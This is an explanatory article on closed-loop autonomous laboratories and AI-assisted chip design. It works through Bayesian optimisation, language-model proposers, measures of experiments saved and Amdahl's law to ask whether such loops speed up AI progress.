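# Automated AI research and machine-designed, robot-built hardware: can the loop speed up AI progress?

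## The loop of proposing, building, testing and learning

Automated research and development combines software that proposes designs, machines that make them and instruments that measure the results. This cycle is a closed experimental loop when the measured result of one design automatically informs the choice of the next. In an autonomous laboratory, or self-driving lab, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Researchers run these labs in chemistry, materials science, biology and mechanical engineering. Automated research matters for forecasts of AI progress because AI systems now also help design chips and training software that engineers use to build new AI systems.

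### One turn of a loop

A robot cell at Boston University searches for plastic shapes that absorb as much energy as possible when crushed, as a car's crumple zone must. In *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership*, Snapp, Verdier and colleagues (2024) scored each part for efficiency. The score is the energy the part absorbs before the stress on it passes a threshold, divided by the energy it would absorb if it held exactly that stress until it was completely flat. Simulation predicts this score badly because the walls buckle, deform permanently and press against one another, so the team had to make and crush real parts.

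Each loop starts when one of the cell's five 3D printers is free. A surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute and is fitted to past results, predicts how untested shapes will score and how uncertain each prediction is. The software uses the predicted scores and uncertainties to pick the next shape and plastic, a method called Bayesian optimisation. Eleven numbers define a shape, including its height, its wall thickness and how the wall is fluted and twisted. The software writes a print file and the printer makes the part. A robot arm lifts the part onto a scale and then into a press, which closes at 2 millimetres a minute until the force reaches 4.5 kilonewtons or the plates nearly touch. The software computes the score and adds it to the data used to choose the next shape and plastic.

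The cell ran about 50 of these tests a day and 25,387 in all, of which 13,250 gave valid data. Its best single part scored 75.2%, and repeats of that design averaged 73.1%. The previous record was 71.8%, for balsa wood.

### Who or what performs each step

Each turn of the loop has four steps: propose, build, test and learn. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving experimental platform for 3D sand printing*, use nearly the same four for a cell that prints and breaks sand moulds for metal casting. A person, a fixed machine or a learned system can perform any of the steps. A fixed machine repeats a programmed routine regardless of earlier results, while a learned system acts on what it has learned from data. "Automated" covers both, which causes much confusion. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction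 between robotic laboratories, which run predefined operations, and self-driving ones, where each result changes the next experiment.

An engineer proposes a design by drawing on training, past failures and a guess about the mechanism. A machine can instead work through a fixed list, as the Boston cell did in an earlier study. In *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*, Gongora, Xu and colleagues (2020) had it print and crush 600 designs on a regular grid, three copies of each, without human help. This was fully automated but not a loop, because no result changed the list. If a surrogate model replaces the list, each new design depends on the results of those before it.

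Even in advanced laboratories, machines that follow fixed instructions do most of the building. The Boston printers, for example, follow their file line by line. A technician would notice a clogged nozzle and correct for it, but learned systems can't yet do this reliably. Some laboratories now use large language models to turn a plan into commands for the equipment. This makes errors more serious, because a wrong command can break an instrument or waste scarce material.

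A fixed machine has an advantage in testing because it crushes every part the same way, so the scores are comparable. A learned system is useful when an instrument's output needs interpretation, for example when a trained model identifies a compound from an X-ray pattern. The system's mistakes then enter the data as if they were measurements, unless a person or a second instrument catches them.

In the learning step, a fixed machine only stores the result, whereas a learned system refits its surrogate model to all the results so far. People can also learn how to fix the process itself, and the Boston campaign depended on this, although the software chose nearly all the shapes. Up to test 4,829 the software scored every part at one fixed stress threshold. The team then had it track each part's best threshold as well, and the top score rose from 45% to 55%. Later they found that removing plastic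 parts from a heated print bed could deform them. After they let the parts cool first, the top score rose from 60% to 68%. The last large gain, from 70.6% to 75.2%, came after they noticed that the surrogate model underrated the best parts and refitted it only to data near the best part so far. Snapp and colleagues report that large jumps typically came either from luck or from human interventions like these.

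### How closed a loop is

Several research groups have proposed scales of autonomy, most modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) grades systems by what people still have to do.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculates or searches on explicit request | Set the question, the hypotheses and the experiments, and draw the conclusions |
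| 1 | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2 | Links several tasks and may propose experiments | Select, approve and carry information between steps |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments and updates its model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4 | Forms its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
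| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process |

The closed experimental loop begins at level 3. By these definitions, the Boston cell is at that level because people fixed the objective, the family of shapes and the plastics. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) also sets the threshold for a self-driving lab at level 3 of a similar scale.

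However, different scales can rate the same laboratory differently. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) places A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, at level IV of five, the same level as the Boston cell. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which concerns large shared facilities, uses A-Lab as an example of level 5, full autonomy. On King's wording, A-Lab fits level 3, because its instruments and domain are given in advance.

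A stricter test in *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) avoids some of this by counting a loop as closed only if the system completes it with no mandatory human decisions. The Boston loop passes because people confirmed the software's verdicts on failed prints afterwards, while the machines kept running. If each new shape had needed human approval, the same equipment would have had to wait for people every time. None of these scales measures quality, and King notes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or wrong results.

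### Better products and better designers

In a closed experimental loop, results improve the next design. In an AI feedback loop, AI improves something that engineers use to make better AI. A robot that finds a better catalyst completes only the experimental loop, because the catalyst does not improve the method that found it.

The two are easy to confuse because the surrogate model does become more accurate as results come in. But that improvement comes from data about catalysts, not from the catalyst itself. It is also limited to the problem being studied. A model fitted to data from crushing thousands of plastic shells is no better at designing software.

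*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes AI feedback loops that work by improving software, improving chips and producing more chips. These feedback loops do not require a closed experimental loop. For example, engineers might use an AI system to help lay out a chip, check each step by hand and train a better AI system on the finished chips two years later. AI has then helped produce better AI, but slowly and with people involved at every stage. A single process can be both kinds of loop if a program changes the code that trains an AI model, runs the training, uses the score to choose its next change, and then hands the work to the improved model. Even then, progress may not accelerate, because each round may bring a smaller gain than the last.

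### Two origins

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an AI feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before any working example existed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and he expected such machines to create all later ones. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His premises support one round of improvement, but an explosion also requires the gains to stay large enough, and arrive soon enough, round after round. The argument also concerns only design, and a designed machine still has to be manufactured and tested.

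The closed experimental loop came out of laboratory practice. According to King, Jan Żytkow and colleagues were the first to let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) then described a system that carried out the whole cycle. It formed hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes, chose growth experiments on strains that lacked particular genes, ran them with a laboratory robot, discarded the hypotheses that the data contradicted, and began again. Its method of choosing experiments cut costs a hundredfold compared with choosing at random and threefold compared with always choosing the cheapest experiment, and it was competitive with human choices.

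By 2009 the project's robot, Adam, had tested 20 hypotheses about which genes encode 13 yeast enzymes. King, who built Adam, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. But according to the University of Cambridge, the biologist Stephen Oliver and a colleague helped construct the model of yeast metabolism that Adam reasoned from and designed the basic format of its experiments. A second robot, Eve, screened compounds for use as drugs, relying less on explicit hypotheses and more on a search guided by data. King traces today's self-driving labs to Eve.

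### The path of a chip

Chip development combines the two kinds of loop. Architects first decide how many arithmetic units and how much memory a chip will have, and how data will move between them. Engineers then write the register-transfer level (RTL) code that describes the circuits, and check it in simulation. In layout, software translates this code into logic gates, places every gate and memory block on the silicon, and routes the wires. Throughout, designers use electronic design automation (EDA) tools and trade off power, performance and area (PPA).

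At tape-out, the company sends the finished design for manufacture. The factory, or fab, then builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers. Fixing a mistake found after tape-out can require another pass through the fab. During packaging, machines cut the wafer into separate chips and connect each one to a base and, in many AI chips, to stacks of memory. In the last stage, bring-up, engineers power up the first samples, look for faults and get software running on them.

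Before tape-out, a loop can run quickly because the tools estimate the power, performance and area (PPA) of each candidate layout without anyone having to build it. These estimates are calculated, and the real chip can't be measured until it has been fabricated. The AI feedback loop takes even longer, because it is complete only when enough new chips are training or running AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading AI model takes about three months, introducing new chip technology and printing a stock of chips take many months, and building new fabs takes years.

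Even a large speedup at one stage can shorten the whole project only slightly. If chip layout took two months of a two-year project, software that finished it in a day would shorten the project by at most a twelfth, though it might also produce a better chip.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Only a controlled comparison can show directly that a loop saves experiments, and the size of the saving depends on the method it is compared with. After the 1,800 grid tests in Boston, Gongora and colleagues ran six campaigns of 100 tests each on the same cell, using a surrogate model to choose the tests. Five of the six found a structure tougher than the best one predicted from the grid. This is good evidence that choosing tests helped on this task, though a grid is a weak baseline. The figure for the sand-printing cell of Hu and colleagues is far larger, a 1,148-fold reduction in experiments,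 but it comes from dividing the 68,921 possible combinations of settings, which no foundry would test in full, by the 60 that the cell tried.

Case reports show that a loop can run for months and reach a useful result, but not how long another method would have taken. Snapp and colleagues state that they did not set out to benchmark acceleration. Surveys of people who run autonomous laboratories give better evidence about breakdowns and how working time is spent, though their results depend on who chooses to answer.

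A company announcement is evidence that a firm uses a tool, but the firm selects the figures, and outsiders can seldom see what it compared them with. Benchmarks rank AI systems fairly on fixed tasks, but a higher score does not necessarily shorten a whole project, which includes work that the benchmark leaves out. Growth models start from assumptions about quantities such as the returns to research, meaning the number of times a technology's performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Researchers can use these models to find the values at which AI progress would accelerate, but they need measurements to tell whether the real values lie in that range.

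## How the next design is chosen, and how much time a closed loop can save

A laboratory can test only a small fraction of the designs it could make, so the number of tests a search needs depends heavily on the rule for choosing the next one. Bayesian optimisation is a common rule in autonomous laboratories and suits searches in which each test takes a lot of time or money. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the typical case as a design with at most about 20 adjustable numbers and a budget of a few hundred tests. The search starts with a small set of tested designs, often picked at random, and then follows the same cycle as the Boston cell, refitting the surrogate model as results come in. To choose a test, the software combines each candidate's predicted score and uncertainty into a single measure of how worthwhile the test would be, then picks the candidate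 with the highest value.

### Predictions from a Gaussian process

The surrogate model is usually a Gaussian process, which represents the unknown score of every possible design as a random quantity with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. Similar designs are assumed to have similar scores. A formula called the kernel turns the distance between two designs into a correlation between their scores, which is close to 1 for near-identical designs and close to 0 for very different ones.

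Suppose that before any test the model predicts a score of 0.50 for every design, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 0.20. The first design tested then scores 0.80, which is 0.30 above the prediction. For another design whose score has correlation ρ with the tested one, the prediction becomes 0.50 + 0.30ρ and the standard deviation becomes 0.20 × √(1 − ρ²). The prediction rises to 0.77, give or take 0.09, for a similar design with ρ = 0.9, but only to 0.53, give or take 0.20, for a very different one with ρ = 0.1. With many results, the software does the same calculation with matrices.

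The kernel has settings that control how quickly the score can change as each number in the design changes. The software usually picks the settings that make the observed results most probable. If the real scores change more abruptly than these settings allow, the model will underestimate the uncertainty in its predictions for designs between tested ones. A model fitted to the whole range of designs can also be inaccurate for the best ones, as the Boston team found when their model's predictions for the best plastic shells were too low.

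### Expected improvement

The most common way to combine prediction and uncertainty is expected improvement (EI), the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. According to Frazier, Močkus proposed the method in 1975 and Jones and colleagues popularised it in 1998. *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives the formula in this form:

EI = (m − f)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (m − f)/s

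Here f is the best score measured so far, m is the candidate's predicted score, and s is the standard deviation of that prediction. z is the number of standard deviations by which m is above or below f. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z, which equals the model's probability that the candidate will beat f. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. EI rises with both the prediction and its uncertainty.

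Suppose the best result so far is f = 0.85, and two candidates remain.

| Candidate | m | s | z | Φ(z) | φ(z) | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.841 | 0.242 | 0.054 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.401 | 0.387 | 0.057 |

The software tests B first, although the model predicts that A will beat the record and B will fall short. A has an 84% chance of setting a new record and B only 40%, but the average gain from a success is 0.06 for A and 0.14 for B. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) gives such differences in gain as the main argument for using expected improvement instead of an older rule, which would pick A because it maximises only the probability of a new record.

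B scores only slightly higher than A. If the model's uncertainty about B were 0.19 instead of 0.20, B would score 0.053 and A would go first. So the choice depends on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimate as well as the prediction.

Other rules weigh the same two numbers differently. A greedy rule picks A because it has the highest prediction. The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. With a multiple of two, A scores 1.00 and B scores 1.20, so this rule picks B. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of scores at random from the model and tests whichever design scores best in that draw.

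Expected improvement also accounts for only the next test. It is optimal if one test remains and the laboratory must choose its final design from those it has tested, but a longer campaign might gain more from a test that mainly improves the model's predictions. Planning several tests ahead is usually too hard to compute. Frazier notes that in the few special problems where researchers could compute the ideal plan, one-step rules performed nearly as well, in one case within 2%.

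### Generative models and language models as proposers

Bayesian optimisation chooses among candidates that people have already described, such as the Boston shells, each described by eleven numbers. A generative model can propose designs that nobody has listed. Engineers train it on many known examples, such as molecules or crystals, and the patterns it learns serve as its prior knowledge for producing plausible new ones.

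A generative model may assign a high probability to a molecule because it resembles the training examples, but that doesn't mean the molecule will perform well, and the probability can't be used as s in the formula above. To use expected improvement, engineers need a second model that predicts performance and estimates its own error. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, discusses GNoME, a deep-learning system that generates large numbers of candidate stable crystal structures. Li argues that such a prediction supports a candidate only under the model that made it, and is not experimental proof of what the material does.

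A language-model agent receives the goal, the permitted options and the past results as text, then proposes the next experiments and gives its reasons. It brings knowledge from published science, whereas a Gaussian process usually starts with no information on which ligands or solvents tend to work. This should help most in the first rounds, when there are few results to learn from.

*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 language models with Bayesian optimisation on six sets of chemical reactions. Chemists had already measured the outcomes, so the team could replay each search by looking up results. The strongest models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five sets with a single objective, and their advantage was larger where good conditions were rare. The team still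 recommends Bayesian optimisation for continuous settings, competing objectives and unfamiliar chemistry. Some language models also repeated experiments or suggested options outside the permitted list, and the invalid suggestions counted against the budget.

The main difficulty with language models is estimating uncertainty. An agent that only names its next experiments gives no value of s, and if asked for one, the number it gives may not match how often it is wrong. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, therefore studied the models' choices. They ran five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven sets of past results, and used one Gaussian process to estimate each chosen candidate's uncertainty. When asked to reason first, the models favoured less uncertain candidates than any rule based on a surrogate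 model did, even the greedy one. They mostly picked designs close to those already listed in the prompt. Their written reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but how strongly they stated that intention did not correlate with how novel or rare the chosen designs were.

Akke and colleagues also measured how far new results shifted the models' apparent beliefs. A rational forecaster who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today, so the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable. The models failed this test by overreacting, and their apparent beliefs shifted most after the first batch of results.

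To measure how much chemical knowledge helped, the team ran the same searches with full chemical names, with generic labels, and with the options disguised as unrelated things such as cars, animals and trees. Chemical knowledge was worth about one batch of experiments on average, though the 95% interval ran from slightly below zero to 2.6 batches. No set-up beat the best statistical method on average across the data sets.

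These findings seem to conflict with those of MacKnight and colleagues, who reported that language models explored more widely than Bayesian optimisation. Part of the difference may arise because the two groups measured exploration differently. MacKnight and colleagues measured how evenly a campaign used the options for each ingredient. A campaign that swaps one ingredient at a time can eventually use most of the options while every proposal stays close to an earlier one, and only Akke and colleagues' measure would detect that closeness. The models and data sets also differed, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

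Researchers also dispute whether language models use the results at all. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, shuffled the measurements shown to an agent choosing genes to switch off, so that each gene was paired with another gene's result. With an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the true results gave no consistent advantage over the shuffled ones across five data sets. In one, the agent found an average of 59.4 useful genes with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the agent's choices came from prior knowledge. Akke and colleagues suggest that the agent may instead have stayed close to the list of tested candidates, which shuffling leaves intact, and so chosen similarly whatever the results.

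Both teams recommend that the language model supply knowledge while a statistical model handles the data. When Akke and colleagues gave the models a tool that reported the surrogate's uncertainty, the bias towards familiar designs shrank by about half. It shrank further when they removed the past results from the prompt, so that the data reached the language model only through the tool. Seven data sets were too few to show whether the final results improved as well. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a laboratory that divides the work this way. It passes both the language model's suggestions and the experimental feedback through a surrogate model so that researchers can measure the effect of each. The evidence for such hybrids is good but not uniform. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites work by Cissé and colleagues in which hybrids beat Bayesian optimisation alone, especially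 when a language model suggested the first experiments, but the language model did as well or better by itself in some settings.

### Batches and slow measurements

A laboratory with several machines leaves most of them idle if it waits for each result before choosing the next test. To run five tests at once, it can score each possible set of five candidates by the expected amount by which the set's best result will beat the record, then run the set with the highest score. This is better than running the five candidates with the highest individual expected improvement, because those are often so similar that testing one would make testing the other four unnecessary.

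This is slow to compute, so Frazier describes a shortcut called the constant liar. The software picks the first candidate, assumes its test has returned a set value, usually the predicted score, and refits the model. The assumed result removes the uncertainty around the first pick, which steers the second pick elsewhere. The batch method also works when machines finish at different times, as the five Boston printers do. The software treats the tests still running as fixed and chooses only the new one.

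A search that runs tests in batches may need more tests in total, because the software has fewer chances to learn from results before choosing the next designs. With 100 tests in batches of five, it gets only 20 sets of results. The search can still finish much sooner. If each test takes a day and the less informed choices raise the total from 100 tests to 150, five machines need 30 days, while one machine testing one design at a time would have needed 100.

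When the real measurement is slow, a laboratory can use a quick, less accurate one for most candidates. An engineer designing a wing, for example, might run a rough simulation many times and an accurate one rarely. A laboratory can't plan this mix with ordinary expected improvement, because a rough result never counts as a new record, so its expected improvement is always zero. Frazier recommends rules that value a test by the information it gives about the whole range of designs. One is the knowledge gradient, which estimates how much a test would raise the best predicted score across all designs.

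### Two measures of experiments saved

Researchers compare a loop with a reference method, such as random testing, in two ways. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define them as follows:

Acceleration factor: AF = n_ref / n_loop

Enhancement factor: EF(n) = y_loop(n) / y_ref(n)

In the first formula, n_ref and n_loop are the numbers of experiments the reference method and the loop need to reach the same target score. In the second, y_loop(n) and y_ref(n) are the best scores the loop and the reference method have found after n experiments.

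The acceleration factor depends on the target score, and the enhancement factor depends on the number of experiments. Suppose random testing first reaches a score of 0.80 at its 60th experiment and 0.85 at its 240th, while a closed loop reaches those scores at its 20th and 40th. The acceleration factor is 3 for the lower target and 6 for the higher one. If the best random result after 40 experiments is 0.78, the enhancement factor at that point is 0.85/0.78, or about 1.09, so the loop's best score is about 9% higher even though it reached 0.85 six times as fast.

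High targets favour the loop because random testing needs a great many tests to reach them. Adesiji and colleagues estimate the typical best result of n random tests as the score that the best of them has an even chance of beating. On this estimate, 100 random tests typically reach the top 0.7% of all designs, while reaching the top 0.1% takes about 690. The enhancement factor against random testing, however, can't exceed the best possible score divided by the median score. If the median design yields 50% and the best yields 100%, the factor can be at most 2.

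### From experiments to days

Neither factor measures calendar time. The acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues collected from published studies range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, but all are based on the number of experiments and leave out how long each one takes and the time spent before and after the search.

A hypothetical project needs 100 experiments at 2 days each, followed by 300 days of scale-up (turning a laboratory sample into something a factory can produce), for a total of 500 days. In this example, an autonomous laboratory cuts each experiment to half a day and chooses experiments better.

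| Invented project | Experiments | Days per experiment | Days of experiments | Days of scale-up | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 100 | 2 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Faster experiments only | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Faster, with AF of 1.3 | 77 | 0.5 | 38 | 300 | 338 |
| Faster, with AF of 6 | 17 | 0.5 | 8 | 300 | 308 |

Raising the acceleration factor from 1.3 to 6 saves only 30 more days here, or 6% of the original project. Faster handling alone saves 150 days. Even if the experiments took no time, the project would still last 300 days.

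This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for programs that can run only partly in parallel. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) states it as:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

In Amdahl's setting, P is the share of the work that can run in parallel and N is the number of processors. For a research project, P is the share of the original time that the loop affects and N is how many times faster that share becomes. In the invented project, P is 200/500, or 0.4. If the loop needs one-sixth as many experiments, each four times as fast, N is 24 and the whole project becomes 1.62 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − P), here 1.67, however large N becomes.

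The law predicts a small time saving only when the fixed step is large. With 10 days of scale-up instead of 300, the same loop would cut the project from 210 days to 18. The formula also assumes that scale-up time stays the same, but a loop that scores designs partly on how easy they are to manufacture might shorten it. A laboratory could also use its extra capacity to solve more problems in the same time, instead of finishing one project sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to people working with AI, cites this counterargument, known as Gustafson's law.

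Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2022), in *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, measured how much a closed loop sped up a catalyst search run entirely on computers. They timed a researcher doing each task by hand and software doing the same task. Software set up a clean catalyst surface in 2 seconds instead of 16 minutes, and several other tasks ran up to 1,000 times as fast, but the search as a whole became only about 10 times as fast.

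Almost all the time went into physics simulations, which took 72 hours for each arrangement of atoms in the manual version and 20 hours in the automated one, a factor of 3.6. Choosing candidates with a surrogate model cut the number of candidates to a third. Multiplied together, these two gains give roughly the overall factor of 10. The thousandfold gains hardly change it because they apply to minutes of work. Replacing most of the simulations with a trained model raised the estimated overall speedup to between 15 and 20 times.

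These numbers are rough because they come from timing one researcher and from comparing the search with random selection, which Kavalsky and colleagues admit does not reflect how scientists really choose. Kavalsky and colleagues also distinguish the time a project takes from the time a researcher spends on it. A script that saves a scientist half an hour of typing may not noticeably shorten the project, but it frees the scientist for other work.

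### What sets the floor

The time it takes to make and measure one sample limits how fast any physical loop can run. With more machines, a laboratory can run more tests per day, but each round must still wait for the results of the previous one. If a part takes six hours to make and test, and the search needs at least 15 rounds, the search will take at least 90 hours however many machines the laboratory buys. Some measurements are slow by nature, such as a test of how long a battery lasts.

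Noise increases the number of experiments needed, because halving the random error of an average takes four times as many measurements. Noise also makes the record f unreliable, since the best score so far may partly be luck. Frazier notes that users often replace it with the highest predicted score among the tested designs. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise had little effect on the best enhancement factor, but it greatly increased the number of experiments needed to reach that factor where good designs occupied only a small, sharp peak.

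Neither factor includes the time lost to failures and repairs. Only about half of the Boston cell's tests gave valid data, so each usable result took nearly two tests. In the catalyst search, Kavalsky and colleagues estimated that a person lost about nine hours noticing and restarting stopped jobs, mainly because jobs also stop at night and at weekends. Software can restart a simulation automatically, but a jammed robot often has to wait for a technician.

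Scale-up is often the longest step that a closed loop does not speed up. Kavalsky and colleagues point out that robotic laboratories rarely test a material under the conditions of a working device, so a material that does well in the loop may fail later and send the project back to the search. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects AI to speed up mathematics and theoretical computer science first, because a computer can check many of their results. For experimental fields, it proposes that laboratories sell robotic experiments as a service, and that experienced scientists discard weak ideas before they reach the queue.

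## Controlled comparisons with random search and human experts

To measure how many experiments a closed loop saves, a laboratory has to run a second search by another method. The extra experiments often add nothing to the science, and few laboratories run them. Adesiji and colleagues reviewed such comparisons in a 2025 preprint, which appeared in a journal issue in 2026. They first searched a publications database for "Bayesian optimization" together with "benchmark" and got 4,245 results, many of them tests on mathematical functions without laboratory experiments. A search for "self-driving lab" found 111 studies, only 40% of which had tried to measure performance against another method. The final review covers 42 studies and 63 comparisons, and its table lists 33 acceleration factors.

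### Where the 33 factors come from

The most informative comparisons use new physical experiments. The laboratory makes and tests fresh samples for both searches, so normal variation between samples affects both. Replaying old data, as MacKnight and colleagues did with their chemical reactions, costs less. Researchers can repeat such a search hundreds of times and know the best result in advance, but a method can pick only designs that someone has already tested, and any measurement errors remain in the data. In a simulation, a formula or a physics model supplies every result.

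Grouping the 33 factors by source gives the following:

| Source of results | Factors | Lowest | Median | Highest | Human as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New physical experiments | 7 | 2.5 | 18 | 56.25 | 0 |
| Replayed data | 19 | 1.3 | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Simulation | 7 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 25 | 1 |
| All | 33 | 1.3 | 6 | 100 | 2 |

Most of the reference methods are weak. The loop is compared with random search in 19 cases, with a grid or an evenly spread sample in six, and with another algorithm in six. Only two factors have a human as the reference, and neither comes from new physical experiments. One of the seven physical comparisons, from *Using simulation to accelerate autonomous experimentation*, is between a Bayesian optimiser that starts with simulation results and one that starts without them, so it measures the value of the simulation more than that of the loop.

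The median saving is highest in real laboratories, partly because of how the studies counted experiments. The factor of 37.5, for example, comes from Smart Dope, a robot that makes quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals) in a search with nine adjustable settings. Bateni and colleagues, who built it, ran 150 experiments spread evenly over the settings and fitted the surrogate model to the results. The loop then beat the best of the 150 within four more experiments, and 150 divided by 4 is 37.5. But if the 150 experiments used to fit the model count towards the loop's total, it needed 154 experiments to beat what the reference had found in 150, and saved nothing at that target.

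Two of the seven factors come from the Boston crushing robot of Gongora and colleagues, and both use its grid of 1,800 tests as the reference. A full campaign took 100 tests, which gives a factor of 18. In a separate timed campaign, the robot matched the grid's best toughness after 12 hours and 32 tests, which gives a factor of 56.25. The grid included three copies of each design, so counting designs instead of tests would lower the factors to about 6 and 19. The copies helped the grid by averaging out printing errors, though testing 1,200 more designs instead might have helped it more.

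The review attributes the factor of 56.25 to expected improvement, but Gongora and colleagues chose those 32 tests by maximum variance, which picks the design with the most uncertain prediction, regardless of how good it might be. Three of the six campaigns of 100 tests also used maximum variance, and two of those three found a tougher structure than the grid did. The surrogate model still picked the final design in these campaigns. Even so, the grid was probably a poor reference if tests chosen without regard to toughness can match it with less than a fiftieth as many tests.

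Gongora and colleagues also simulated a fairer comparison that gave each method 100 tests. With heavy measurement noise, expected improvement typically reached over 90% of the best possible toughness and evenly spread sampling reached 75%, a ratio of about 1.2. Adesiji and colleagues also give an enhancement factor of 1.2 for the robot's physical experiments. The same robot and family of parts therefore have an acceleration factor of 56 and an enhancement factor of 1.2. A reader who sees only the larger number could easily expect far better parts than the loop produces.

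### The range of results and the best time to use a loop

The highest factor in the table, 100, comes from Ada, a robot that makes thin palladium films. Its makers wanted films that conduct well and need little heat to process. They fitted a model to the robot's measurements and compared the loop with random search on that model. The loop needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples. A laboratory is unlikely to make 10,000 films to check this, and any error in the model near the best designs would distort the factor.

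Adesiji and colleagues found that acceleration factors tend to rise with the number of adjustable settings, which they call a "blessing of dimensionality". Random search does worse as settings are added because good designs usually become a smaller share of the possibilities. But the trend is loose. Among searches with four settings, the factors from comparisons with random search alone range from 2 to 100. Three replayed comparisons on the toughness of structures differed mainly in the surrogate model and gave factors of 2, 4 and 8.

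The timing of the benefit is more regular. In the published data, the enhancement factor rises at first, peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting, and then declines as random search catches up. A search with four settings should therefore benefit most at around 40 to 80 experiments. If a laboratory can test most of the possible designs anyway, the order in which it tests them hardly matters.

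The height of the peak varies widely, mainly because researchers use "enhancement factor" for two different quantities. Studies that compare the best scores found by each method report values between 1 and 2. Studies that count how many good designs each method found report values as high as 23. The second quantity is useful to a laboratory that wants many candidates for later testing, but a value of 23 doesn't mean that the best candidate is 23 times as good.

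### Chemists against an optimiser

*Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) compared a Bayesian optimiser with 50 expert chemists. The task was to raise the yield of a reaction used to build complex molecules. According to *CIME4R*, the options were 12 ligands (molecules that tune the catalyst), four bases, four solvents and two numerical settings. The chemists chose among them in a computer game that used yields already measured in the laboratory. The optimiser ran 50 times, with up to 100 experiments per run.

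According to Adesiji and colleagues, the chemists achieved 15% higher yields than the optimiser in the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the optimiser's average had passed theirs. It consistently found conditions with a yield above 99% within its allotted experiments, and within 50 experiments it found the best combination in the data, which none of the chemists found.

The chemists' early lead probably came from their knowledge of similar reactions, since the optimiser started at random. That lead lasted fewer than 15 experiments, which fits the estimate by Akke and colleagues that chemical knowledge is worth about one batch. Later, the chemists' habits may have held them back. *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* describes changing one variable at a time as the most common conventional strategy, and notes that it misses interactions,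 such as a solvent that works well only with a particular ligand. In the run that *CIME4R* traces, the optimiser kept its best early ligand for three rounds. It then tried other ligands with the base and solvent fixed, and built on the best result to reach a 100% yield.

The review gives no single acceleration factor for this study. The factor would be below 1 for a yield that the chemists typically reached in their first few experiments, and it has no finite value for the best combination, because no chemist found that combination.

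All of this used stored data. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2021), a referee described the first version's tests as retrospective except for one "pseudo-prospective" example. Shields was also modest about the gap between people and software, calling synthetic chemists "pretty good at tackling these problems on their own" in Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021).

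Nakayama, Shimizu and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning of Bayesian optimization for materials synthesis*, studied the much simpler problem of finding the best temperature for making a material, using simulated trials. Human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the optimiser needed ten, which gives the factor of 1.3 at the bottom of the review's range. The optimiser did this only with a suitable rule and settings, which a laboratory would have to choose before seeing the results. The problem is also close to the best case for human judgement, because with only the temperature to adjust, people can plot the results and see where the peak must lie.

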